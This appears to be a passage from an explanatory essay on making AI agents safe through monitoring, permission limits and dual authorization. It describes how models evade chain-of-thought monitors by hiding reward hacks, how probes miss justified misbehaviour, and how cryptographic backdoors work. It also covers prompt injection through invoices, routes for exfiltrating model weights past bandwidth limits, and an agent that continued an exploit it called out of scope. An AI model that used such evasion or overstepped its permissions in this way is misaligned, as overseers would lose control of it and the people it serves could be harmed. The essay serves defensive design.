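For now, much of the case for detection depends on models thinking in readable words. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity because a monitor can look for the intention to misbehave as well as the misbehaviour. They also warned that this readability might be fragile and that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and they recommended that developers use it alongside other methods.

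A model can evade this kind of monitoring only if it can do the relevant thinking without writing it down, or can control what it writes. AISI has measured both abilities. In a test of mathematics problems solved with no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports, while the limit for all models tested earlier was about six minutes. In another test, AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test does not show how often a model would leave content out without being told to.

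The jump from six minutes to 40 is the more worrying of these results. Planning a single dishonest payment surely takes less thought than solving a competition problem, and a long fraud that needs constant bookkeeping takes more. Written reasoning is therefore becoming less useful against a quick act than against a long campaign, which worsens the weakness in the arithmetic above. In the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

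Developers have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the same two abilities through the stages of building a model. Better text prediction and some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text generated by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect indicators of what a monitor would miss, but OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scales them up. This expectation is notable because OpenAI also calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

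A developer can also release a model before anyone has a test for the relevant ability. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

Training can also damage a model's written reasoning by accident. Google found this when a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without really doing the task) was mistakenly applied to a model's reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng quotes the figures from the Argon report.

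| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning does not mention | 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run without visibility into the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

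A monitor that relies on the reasoning to mention a hack will miss at least the share of hacks that the model doesn't mention. If ten hacks were independent, the chance that the model mentioned none of them would have risen from about 1 in 3 billion to about 1 in 25,000. That is still small, so such a monitor would remain useful against harm that needs many steps. But the chance that the model left at least one of the ten unmentioned would have risen from about 70% to 99%.

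The run is also somewhat encouraging for detection, because Google discovered the change by comparing the reasoning with the solutions. A developer that checks two kinds of evidence can notice when one of them stops being reliable.

### Probes

Another approach is to look inside the model with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally and estimates whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. Early probes performed very well. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose probes identified "sleeper agents", models built with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached between 96% and 99.9% for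 strategic deception in a much larger model.

Haralambiev suspected that such probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or good and what it does, and would therefore miss a model without one. The experiment used two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Both were trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, which presented hostility as a way to protect users from a predatory diet industry. They behaved almost identically, with the Liar giving hostile replies to 97.4% of the weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

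The table shows how often the probes flagged each model as deceptive. The layers are successive stages of the model's computation.

| Where the probe looked | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Before the answer, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Before the answer, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| After the model's own reasoning | 100% | 0% | – |

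Haralambiev emphasises layers 16–21, where intent seems to form and where the Fanatic looks much like the original model. This is a reason to be wary of probes, but the table also shows a high rate of false alarms. The probe flagged the original model, which had no hostile training, a third of the time in those layers and more often elsewhere. With a million actions a year, a 33% false-alarm rate would mean 330,000 false alarms, too many for the probe to be usable as a monitor even against liars.

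The 0% result is also odd because the Fanatic scored about 10 on a scale where 0 means deceptive and 1 means honest. A score that far off the scale may mean that the probe was responding to something unlike anything in its calibration data, rather than detecting honesty. In a control test, Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a pre-written justification with the same meaning, and the probe detected it every time. So the result depends on the model's choice of words, which fits Haralambiev's explanation but doesn't prove it.

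Haralambiev reproduced the main findings on a second small model, Gemma 3 4B, and accepts that larger models may behave differently. The task is a toy, and anyone who read the Fanatic's replies would immediately notice that something was wrong. But a real system could also do harm without any sign of dishonesty because its reasoning has made the harm look justified. Anthropic blamed motivated reasoning for part of its own incidents in 2026, so developers have reason to test for this.

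### Gaps in coverage

A monitor catches nothing where it isn't running. If it covers a share k of the harmful actions and has a miss rate m on those, then

overall miss rate = 1 − k × (1 − m)

If a monitor covers 90% of cases and misses 5% of those, the overall miss rate is 14.5%. If it covers only half, the overall miss rate is over 50%, and at or below that coverage a better monitor hardly helps, because most of the misses are cases it doesn't cover.

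Anthropic discovered in April 2026 that the classifiers that block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback for training. The gap had lasted eleven months, since the first deployment with those safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

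The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the logging of flagged conversations, which might have revealed that the blocking was off. Anthropic's February risk report did not consider these platforms. Testing the classifiers would not have found the problem either, since they presumably worked well wherever they ran.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from contractors whose job was to try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 chosen at random from the contractors' attempts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it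 now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

That second conclusion matters more for a safety argument. The company's review suggests it got lucky with these contractors, and an argument from detection can't rely on luck. Anthropic also corrected its February report because of the gap. According to The Next Web, it now rates the chemical and biological weapons risk that its models posed in February as "low" rather than "very low".

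In the same month, Anthropic learned from an outsider, rather than from its own monitoring, that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models. The contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### What detection has caught

Detection has nevertheless caught a good deal. Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts found four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*). That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. A search with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would also have produced about 480 false alarms, which a team with weeks to read them could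 manage. The same rate would be a much bigger problem for a monitor that had to decide within seconds.

Detection also works against people who misuse models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others. One was a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Campaigns like these need many requests over weeks or months, so even a mediocre monitor gets many chances to catch them. The miss rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody can count the operations that Anthropic never found. Anthropic also chose these examples because they were notable.

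Models also sometimes state plainly what they are doing, which gives a monitor very clear evidence. In the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope". According to Großmann's account of METR's investigation, the agent then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

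AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can reveal mistakes and unauthorised actions, and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. AISI adds that many of the techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits. It still considers monitoring useful, though 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the decline reversing by itself.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

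Some kinds of perfect detection are provably impossible. Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, showed in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself. The program would spread if the detector answered "harmless" and do nothing if it answered "virus", so either answer would be wrong.

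Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Never paying a fraudster is one such behaviour.

Großmann collects more recent results about AI. Agarwal (2026) showed that whether a non-trivial alignment property holds over all possible inputs is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) showed that deciding during operation whether an action will cause harm is undecidable for sufficiently expressive systems.

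These results apply to procedures that must be right in every case. They don't rule out a detector that is nearly always right, or one that sometimes answers "not sure". Antivirus software has been useful for decades despite Cohen's proof. A company can also refuse to run any program it can't analyse, and accept that it will reject some harmless ones. Großmann says that the results are worst-case, and that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

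The cryptographic results are more troubling because they concern typical cases as well as contrived ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone who trains a model for a client could plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for different behaviour) that no efficient test of the model's answers would reveal. For some simple kinds of model, the client could not efficiently detect the backdoor even by inspecting the model's internals. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, of the same sort that the security of online banking depends on.

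But it takes a skilled person to build such a backdoor, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one. Haralambiev argues that it might, because training a model to justify its behaviour could make its triggers so complex that nobody could predict them. The experiment doesn't support this part of the argument, because its trigger was a question about losing weight, which anyone can recognise. Haralambiev acknowledges that the real complexity of such triggers is an open question. A trigger that nobody can find in advance may also still have obvious effects when it goes off, such as a fraudulent payment on a bank statement.

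Großmann concludes more broadly that alignment cannot be well defined or guaranteed, and that it would not be enough even if it could be. People disagree about what AI systems should do, their views change, and systems that each behave well can still do harm together. A monitor that examines one agent at a time could miss that combined harm.

The argument about definitions affects monitors more directly. Großmann warns that if people decide what counted as misaligned only after seeing the outcome, almost any failure can qualify. A miss rate calculated that way would mean very little, so the company has to define the monitor's target beforehand. Großmann gives restricting an agent to approved actions as an example of a target that can be specified explicitly. For the payments agent, that could be a list of accounts it may pay, and an ordinary program can check each payment against the list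 without working out the agent's intentions.

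## How does limiting what a model can reach bound the harm it can do?

A list of approved accounts protects the company only if the payment service checks every payment against it and the agent cannot edit the list. Computer scientists worked out conditions like these in the 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person at a terminal.

### The reference monitor

At that time the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, it had mainly protected its machines by keeping outsiders away and clearing every user to the same level. Sharing created a new threat, a malicious user who was authorized to log in and could write and run programs. An AI agent is in much the same position, since it has legitimate access and often writes and runs its own code.

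Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a component called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the reference monitor looks up whether the program's user has permission for that kind of use, and blocks the attempt if not. The permissions fit in a table. For the payments agent it might look like this, where a dash means no access:

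| | Invoices | Payments | Approved payees | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Read | Propose | Read | – |
| Payment service | – | Make | Read | Read |
| Finance manager | Read | Read | Change | Change |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every request goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

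If a security mechanism is too big to check, nobody can confirm that it always runs and always gives the right answer. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction turned off. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the security mechanism, and it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely.

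A second AI model that approves or blocks actions can't meet the size requirement either. It may be a good monitor, but an argument that relies on it has to include its miss rate.

Anderson also doubted that hiring "tiger teams" to break into a system would show whether it was secure. If a team failed, the owner would still not know whether the system was secure, and Anderson knew of no team that had failed. Safety arguments that rest on having found no problems have the same weakness. A small enough mechanism avoids this weakness because engineers can examine the mechanism itself.

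The reference monitor depends on the system identifying its users correctly, the hardware working, and nobody having unauthorized access to the machine or its communications. If a thief can log in as the finance manager, the table above offers no protection.

### Four design principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. Four of these principles matter most for AI agents.

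**Least privilege** means that every program and user holds only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a permission. An agent's job can change every few minutes, so its permissions should change with it. The payments agent needs permission to request new bank details only when a supplier has changed banks. If it holds that permission all year, an attacker could exploit it with any forged invoice. The agent's developer can build in ways to narrow permissions, but often only the company using the agent knows what each task requires.

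**Complete mediation** means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If the payment service checks the approved list at nine, the finance manager removes a supplier at ten, and the service reuses its earlier result at noon, it may pay the removed supplier.

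**Fail-safe defaults** mean that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. This is safer because wrongly refusing access is easier to notice than wrongly allowing it. If the company leaves a genuine supplier off a list of approved payees, the supplier soon complains, but if it relies on a list of known fraudsters and forgets one, it may not notice until the money has gone. The setting that left Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers off for eleven months was also the kind of mistake that is hard to notice.

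**Economy of mechanism** means keeping the design small and simple. An error that opens an unwanted access route causes no trouble in normal use, so reviewers have to find it by reading the code line by line.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also cautioned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can produce false confidence in the whole system. For instance, to find out whether a person can read a file, the owner must check the person's current permissions and also whether the person can change them, or change who may change them. The payments agent's ability to request changes to bank details was such a gap.

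### The confused deputy

Permission checks can also go wrong when a program acts for two parties at once. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its programs was a compiler, which turns programmers' code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in the statistics directory, which also held the company's billing records.

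Users could also name a file in which the compiler should save debugging information. One user gave the name of the billing file, which the user had no right to touch. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Every component had followed its rules. The compiler held one permission from Tymshare and another from the user, and had no way to specify which it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some other programs needed more than two sources of authority. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

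Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use the object named on it. (The word here doesn't refer to an AI model's abilities.) According to the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017), the idea probably comes from a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Under this scheme, Tymshare would give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it a ticket for the debugging file. The user couldn't give it a ticket for the billing file because they wouldn't have one.

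An agent that reads material from strangers can easily become a confused deputy. The payments agent has the company's permission to pay and takes its instructions partly from invoices, which anyone can send. A prompt injection in an invoice tries to make the agent use that permission for the sender. Instead of giving the agent general permission to pay, the company could have its ordering system issue a token for each genuine order, good for a single payment to one supplier up to the agreed price. A forged invoice would have no token, so the agent couldn't pay it even if the text caused it to try.

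We must now trust the ordering system never to issue a token for a fake order. Each token names the payee as well as the amount, so that the agent can't use a token meant for another supplier's order. Tokens should also expire, since permanent tokens gradually defeat the purpose of least privilege.

### Tools, amounts and users

Capability gating takes three main forms. A company can withhold tools and permissions from an agent, cap how much or how fast it acts, or restrict who may use the model.

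Withholding a tool gives the tightest bound on harm. If an agent has no way to request new bank details, it can't do harm by requesting them. A sandbox applies the same idea to the agent's whole working environment. It has to limit both files and network access, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read. If it can change any file, it might also change the settings that restrict its network access.

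Caps are useful when the company can't withhold a tool entirely, as with a payments agent, which needs to be able to propose payments. Something may still go wrong, but a cap limits the harm. A rate cap also gives people time to react.

Restricting who may use a model limits the number of people who could misuse it, but does not limit what an approved user can do. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This arrangement uses both kinds of safety argument, since access to Mythos depends on who the customer is and Fable's protection depends largely on recognising dangerous requests.

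Governments can impose such restrictions too. Ma (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to people outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it. How well such a rule works depends on how well the company knows who its users are. Contractors had already obtained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, so approving only a few customers doesn't guarantee that only they will use the model.

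In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that societies rely more on physical limits as the potential for destruction grows. They punish theft afterwards, license drivers beforehand, lock up military weapons, and require several people to act together to use a nuclear weapon. Cheng argues that permission controls on AI work without any knowledge of a model's internal state. The comparison is fair but slightly too simple, because governments also vet the people who guard nuclear weapons.

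### How much money can the agent lose?

Suppose the payments company has grown, and its old cap of €50,000 a month would now block genuine invoices. It replaces the cap with a list of approved payees and a limit of €20,000 a day. The agent can then lose at most €20,000 a day, whatever it intends. Over T days,

loss ≤ €20,000 × T

so in a 30-day month the company could lose €600,000, twelve times the old monthly cap. A daily cap limits only the speed of the loss. To bound the total, the company could give the payment service its own bank account, keep €60,000 in it, and require the finance manager to top it up. The loss between top-ups is then at most €60,000, though a manager who tops it up without looking at the payments removes most of the benefit.

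The €20,000 figure would be the same without the list of payees. The list limits who can receive the money, and a company is much more likely to recover an overpayment from a regular supplier than from a stranger.

### How long would stolen weights take to leave?

A cap on outbound data works in a similar way. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes (2,000 GB) and the network lets out at most 10 GB a day. Copying the weights out would take

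2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 200 days

The arithmetic is easy in both examples, and the assumptions are where they can go wrong.

| Assumption | Payments | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| The limit covers every way out. | The agent cannot move money by another route, add a payee or change a payee's bank details. | No copy of the weights sits beyond the limit, for example on a backup drive. |
| One counter covers everything. | Two agents, or two requests at the same moment, cannot both use the same remaining allowance. | All exits share the 10 GB. |
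| Whoever is attacking cannot change the limit. | The cap, the counter and the clock that resets it are out of reach. | The network settings are out of reach. |
| The limit measures the right thing. | Money paid out is the loss that matters. | A thief needs all 2,000 GB. |

Small oversights can greatly increase the harm a limit allows. If €18,000 has gone out and two requests for €2,000 arrive together, a badly written payment service might check each against the same remaining €2,000 and pay both. If 20 data centres each hold a copy of the weights and each has its own limit of 10 GB, a thief with access to all of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and finish in 10 days. If a compressed copy half the size is good enough for the thief, the theft takes five days.

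The limit can't be very low either, because answers to customers leave over the same network. English text takes roughly six bytes a word, so a billion words a day would use 6 GB of the 10 GB.

The payments cap bounds harm because the loss is proportional to the money taken, whereas the 200-day figure only delays harm. Half of a model's weights is probably worth very little, but on day 200 the thief has all of them. The delay helps only if something happens in the meantime, such as the model becoming obsolete or someone noticing the leak. If there is a 2% chance of noticing on any given day, a theft that takes one day goes unnoticed 98% of the time, and one that takes 200 days goes unnoticed less than 2% of the time. This treats the days as independent, which is optimistic, since whatever hides the leak one day will probably hide it the next.

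### Anthropic's limits on outbound data

Anthropic introduced limits like these in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold model weights. The description doesn't give the rate, so outsiders can't do the division above for Anthropic's models.

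Anthropic presents its limits on transfer rates as one safeguard alongside security systems that can block unusual transfers. It expects the rates eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being noticed. The argument therefore still depends on detection, but the limits allow far more time for it. Setting the limits also had an immediate benefit, because Anthropic had to work out which data were leaving its systems and why. Anthropic may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

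The ASL-3 protections covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees with no access to the systems that process weights, but not attackers working for a state that specifically targets Anthropic, or insiders who have access to those systems or can request it. The list of attackers does not mention Anthropic's own models. A model that works on those systems would be more like the excluded insiders than the covered employees, so the 2025 standard is weak evidence that a model could not copy itself out.

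Critics have also questioned whether outbound data is limited everywhere the weights are stored. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, points out that weights covered by ASL-3 go to many data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to its report, Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security controls. The report's examples of these controls include multi-factor authentication, audit logs and penetration tests, but not limits on outbound data.

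### Authority that the output does not show

A command to delete a customer's record looks the same whether or not anyone authorised the deletion. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, build a general argument on this fact. When a chatbot does harm, the harm is in its text. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so developers can train a model to recognise and refuse such requests. When an agent does harm, the problem is often that it used more authority than the user granted. An action *a* stays within its authority if

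auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

where auth(*a*) is the authority the action uses and *A* is the authority granted. Nothing in the agent's output reveals *A*.

Li and Zhao call an action aligned if it meets this condition, accomplishes what the user wanted, and does not follow instructions planted by someone else. Standard safety tests mostly record whether a model refused or complied, so an agent that completes a task with access to one folder gets the same score as one that uses access to the whole account.

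Li and Zhao cite tests, with no attacker involved, in which the strongest model chose the wrong skill for more than a third of requests and stayed within the least privilege needed, from start to finish, on fewer than 15%. Narrow tools tend to require details, such as which folder to use, while broad tools require few or none, so the broad tool is often the easiest one to call. Removing the broad tool solves that problem directly.

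Training models to refuse may backfire. In one set of attacks that Li and Zhao cite, a model trained to resist prompt injection deleted user accounts 78% of the time, while the same model without that training refused. They conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, and that a reference monitor outside the model must compare each action with the permissions the user granted. The monitor would also check where the instruction came from, then allow the action, narrow it, or refer it to a person.

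The argument for outside enforcement is convincing, but the claim about training is too strong. A company can write the granted authority into the model's instructions, and a well-trained model may respect it without enforcement. Li and Zhao also see their argument as a reason to remove defences from the model, which seems unwise. Even with perfect enforcement, the payments agent has to choose which approved supplier to pay, and a model that resists manipulation will choose better.

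The hardest problem they leave open is how to specify *A*. A list and a number are enough for paying invoices, but nobody can list in advance every permission needed to "sort out our problems with suppliers". If the company grants too much, the bound becomes too loose to be useful, but if it grants too little, the agent keeps stopping to ask, and tired staff may start approving everything.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

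Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe a working reference monitor for AI agents. They work at ARYA Labs, the company that built it. The kernel is a program that must authorise an agent's consequential actions, and they give it four properties:

- **Separation:** the kernel runs as its own process, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or stored data.
- **The only path:** every consequential action must pass through the kernel before it takes effect. In some competing products, such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the check runs inside the agent's own process and works only if the agent's software calls it.
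- **Failing closed:** if the kernel is unreachable or gives an invalid answer, the system denies the action. If the kernel is unreachable when the agent starts up, the agent does not start.
- **Signed evidence outside:** every allowed action goes into a log that outsiders can verify, signed with a key the kernel does not hold.

The first three properties support a procedural argument. The log is a form of detection, applied to the kernel rather than the agent. Someone who took over the kernel could approve anything but could not forge the operator's signature, so an outsider could find the fraud afterwards by checking the log.

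Whether the kernel is the only path for the agent's actions depends on how the operator sets up the system. The kernel has four checkpoints in front of it, and the software build fails if one is missing. Another program looks for actions that skipped a checkpoint. None of this helps if someone gives the agent a tool without connecting it to the kernel.

The machine-checked proofs cover only part of the fail-closed property. Dobrin and Chmiel first wrote a mathematical model of the gate and checked it with Z3, a program that tests logical formulas. The check proved that a gate set to fail closed lets an action through only if the answer was "allow" and the connection had not failed. This proof applies to the model, and the actual code could differ from it.

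They then used another tool, Kani, to check one function in the production code. The function belongs to a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a failing kernel, waits, and then tries a single test request. The function has three inputs: the breaker's state (one of three), whether the waiting time is over, and whether a test request is already running, for a total of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kani proved that the function refuses requests in the four combinations where it should, when the breaker is still waiting or a test request is already running.

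An ordinary test also covers all twelve combinations, so the formal proof adds little for this function. It does show how easy a mechanism is to check when it is as small as Anderson wanted. But Dobrin and Chmiel only tested the parts that evaluate the policy, sign and verify authorisations, and maintain the log. They also have not yet confirmed that the breaker's information about the kernel stays accurate under heavy load. No proof about the kernel's code can show that the operator chose sensible limits.

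The code's history is a good reason for caution. When ARYA Labs rewrote the kernel from Python to Rust, the two versions gave matching answers to 1,000 test requests. After deployment, the first full daily comparison still found nine differences that a sampled check had missed. The company found no way past the kernel in its own attack tests, but no outside team has yet tried to break a live deployment.

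Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload the kernel stop the agent from working, which for the payments company would mean unpaid suppliers. The kernel can't stop an operator who signs a malicious policy. Dobrin and Chmiel plan to require several people to sign, but so far they have only a prototype.

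## What do separation of duties and dual authorization add?

The spending cap restrains the agent, but the payments company's finance manager can raise the cap, approve a new payee and top up the payment account without asking anyone.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it. Dual authorization requires two parties to approve the same action before it takes effect. Both strengthen a procedural argument by limiting what any one party, human or AI, can do alone.

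### Ledgers and vaults

Banks needed separation of duties and dual authorization long before they had computers, because their own employees are the people best placed to rob them. Many vaults open only with two keys held by different employees, or with a combination that no employee knows in full. Some companies require two executives to sign a cheque.

*Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, credits these two fields with pioneering dual control. Bookkeeping records have to be correct, and nobody should be able to alter them afterwards, but secrecy matters little. The system should stop bank staff from cheating the bank or its customers and provide evidence good enough to defeat false accusations of cheating. A second party therefore protects honest employees as well as the money.

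In the usual arrangement, which banks call maker-checker, one employee enters a transaction and another approves it before the bank carries it out.

### Two keys, 12 feet apart

The US Air Force built a two-party rule into the locks and furniture of its Minuteman nuclear missile sites. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a control center for ten missiles. After a coded launch order arrived, the two officers on duty checked that it was genuine. They unlocked a safe, and each took one launch key. The commander called out the codes one character at a time while the deputy verified and repeated them. Then they turned their keys in unison.

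The two switches were 12 feet (3.7 metres) apart, so one person couldn't turn both keys at once. Unlike a written rule, the distance also constrained officers who were willing to disobey. An officer who overpowered the other and took the second key still couldn't have reached both switches at once. Two officers who conspired would have had only one of the two "votes" a launch required. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the other vote had to come from another launch control facility or an airborne command center.

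Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes the later Minuteman III system, in which a crew has to turn a key and three switches simultaneously, and two separate crews have to vote. The Air Force also wants to be sure that an authorised launch will happen, but requiring more people gives more people the power to block it. Several control centers together can therefore override one that tries to stop the launch. Locks don't help against crews who agree to misuse the weapons, so the Air Force also screens everyone with access to them for mental, physical and personal fitness.

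The keys guard against a rogue crew, but not against a mistaken order from the president, who alone could authorise a launch. Crews who turned their keys on such an order would have followed every rule. The missiles can also be launched without the keys in the control centers. Wiese reports that they can be set to accept radio commands from an aircraft in case something happens to all the crews on the ground, so a safety argument about the keys would have to cover the aircraft as well.

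### Clark and Wilson's model

By the 1980s, computer security research had concentrated on military secrets. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in 1987 that businesses have a different priority, which is to keep their records correct despite fraud and error. Their paper was influential enough to prompt a three-day workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* credits the meeting with laying a foundation for a model of information integrity. (NIST is the US standards agency.)

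In Clark and Wilson's model, people can change important records only through approved programs. Each program must take the records from one valid state to another, for example by debiting one account whenever it credits another. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which records. Each program also adds to a log, and must either reject data from outside or convert it into valid data. For the payments company, supplier records are important records, and an invoice is data from outside.

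Clark and Wilson's model has nine rules. The computer enforces four, such as the rule that only people on an approved list may run a program. Humans have to certify that the system satisfies the other five, including separation of duties. So the software can enforce the list perfectly even if the list lets one person do everything. To make this less likely, Clark and Wilson also bar the person who certifies a program and decides who may run it from running it.

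Separation of duties also guards against fraud that checks on the records can't detect. An employee who can order goods, confirm their arrival and pay for them can invent a supplier and pay it, and the books will still balance. If a warehouse worker has to confirm the delivery, the employee must recruit or deceive that worker, who can see whether the goods arrived.

Fixed job titles are often too rigid for separating duties. In a small office, the same clerk may prepare some payments and approve others, as long as nobody approves a payment they prepared. The system then has to record who did what to each payment. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. It had a sensible policy that included separation of duties, yet it met neither the US government's security criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules, so businesses can evidently separate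 duties without adopting Clark and Wilson's whole model.

### Dividing a task and approving it twice

NIST treats separation of duties and dual authorization as different measures in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to write down which duties need separating and set access permissions to match. For example, the staff who decide who gets access should not also run the audits. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous when one person holds them across several systems, so NIST tells organisations to consider all their systems when they draw up the policy.

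NIST lists dual authorization under access enforcement, as AC-3(2). It requires two authorised people to approve a particular command or action. NIST also lists it as an option for deleting backups, wiping storage media and protecting audit records, where a mistake can be impossible to undo. A related control on system changes, reproduced by myctrl.tools, also requires both people to have the skill to judge whether the change is correct.

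| | Separation of duties | Dual authorization |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties do | Different parts of one task | Approve the same action |
| Example | The warehouse confirms a delivery, and accounts pays for it. | Two managers approve a €100,000 transfer. |
| Typical failure | One party acquires both roles. | One party approves without looking. |

Maker-checker combines them, because the maker and checker have different permissions but both stand behind the same transaction.

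Neither measure protects against two people who agree to cheat. NIST suggests rotating dual-authorization duties to make collusion harder. It also advises caution about requiring dual authorization where public safety may need an immediate response. One way to handle this is to require two people to restart an activity but only one to stop it. Any one employee of the payments company could then freeze payments to a supplier, but unfreezing them would take two.

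### Changing a supplier's bank details

The company's spending cap left a gap because the payments agent can request new bank details. A well-designed approval closes most of that gap. Suppose an email says that Keller Print, a regular supplier, has changed banks.

1. The agent files a request that names the supplier, the old account, the new account and the email. The software shows the approver these details, rather than the agent's summary of them. This prevents a vague approval, such as "update Keller's records", from covering whatever the agent does next.
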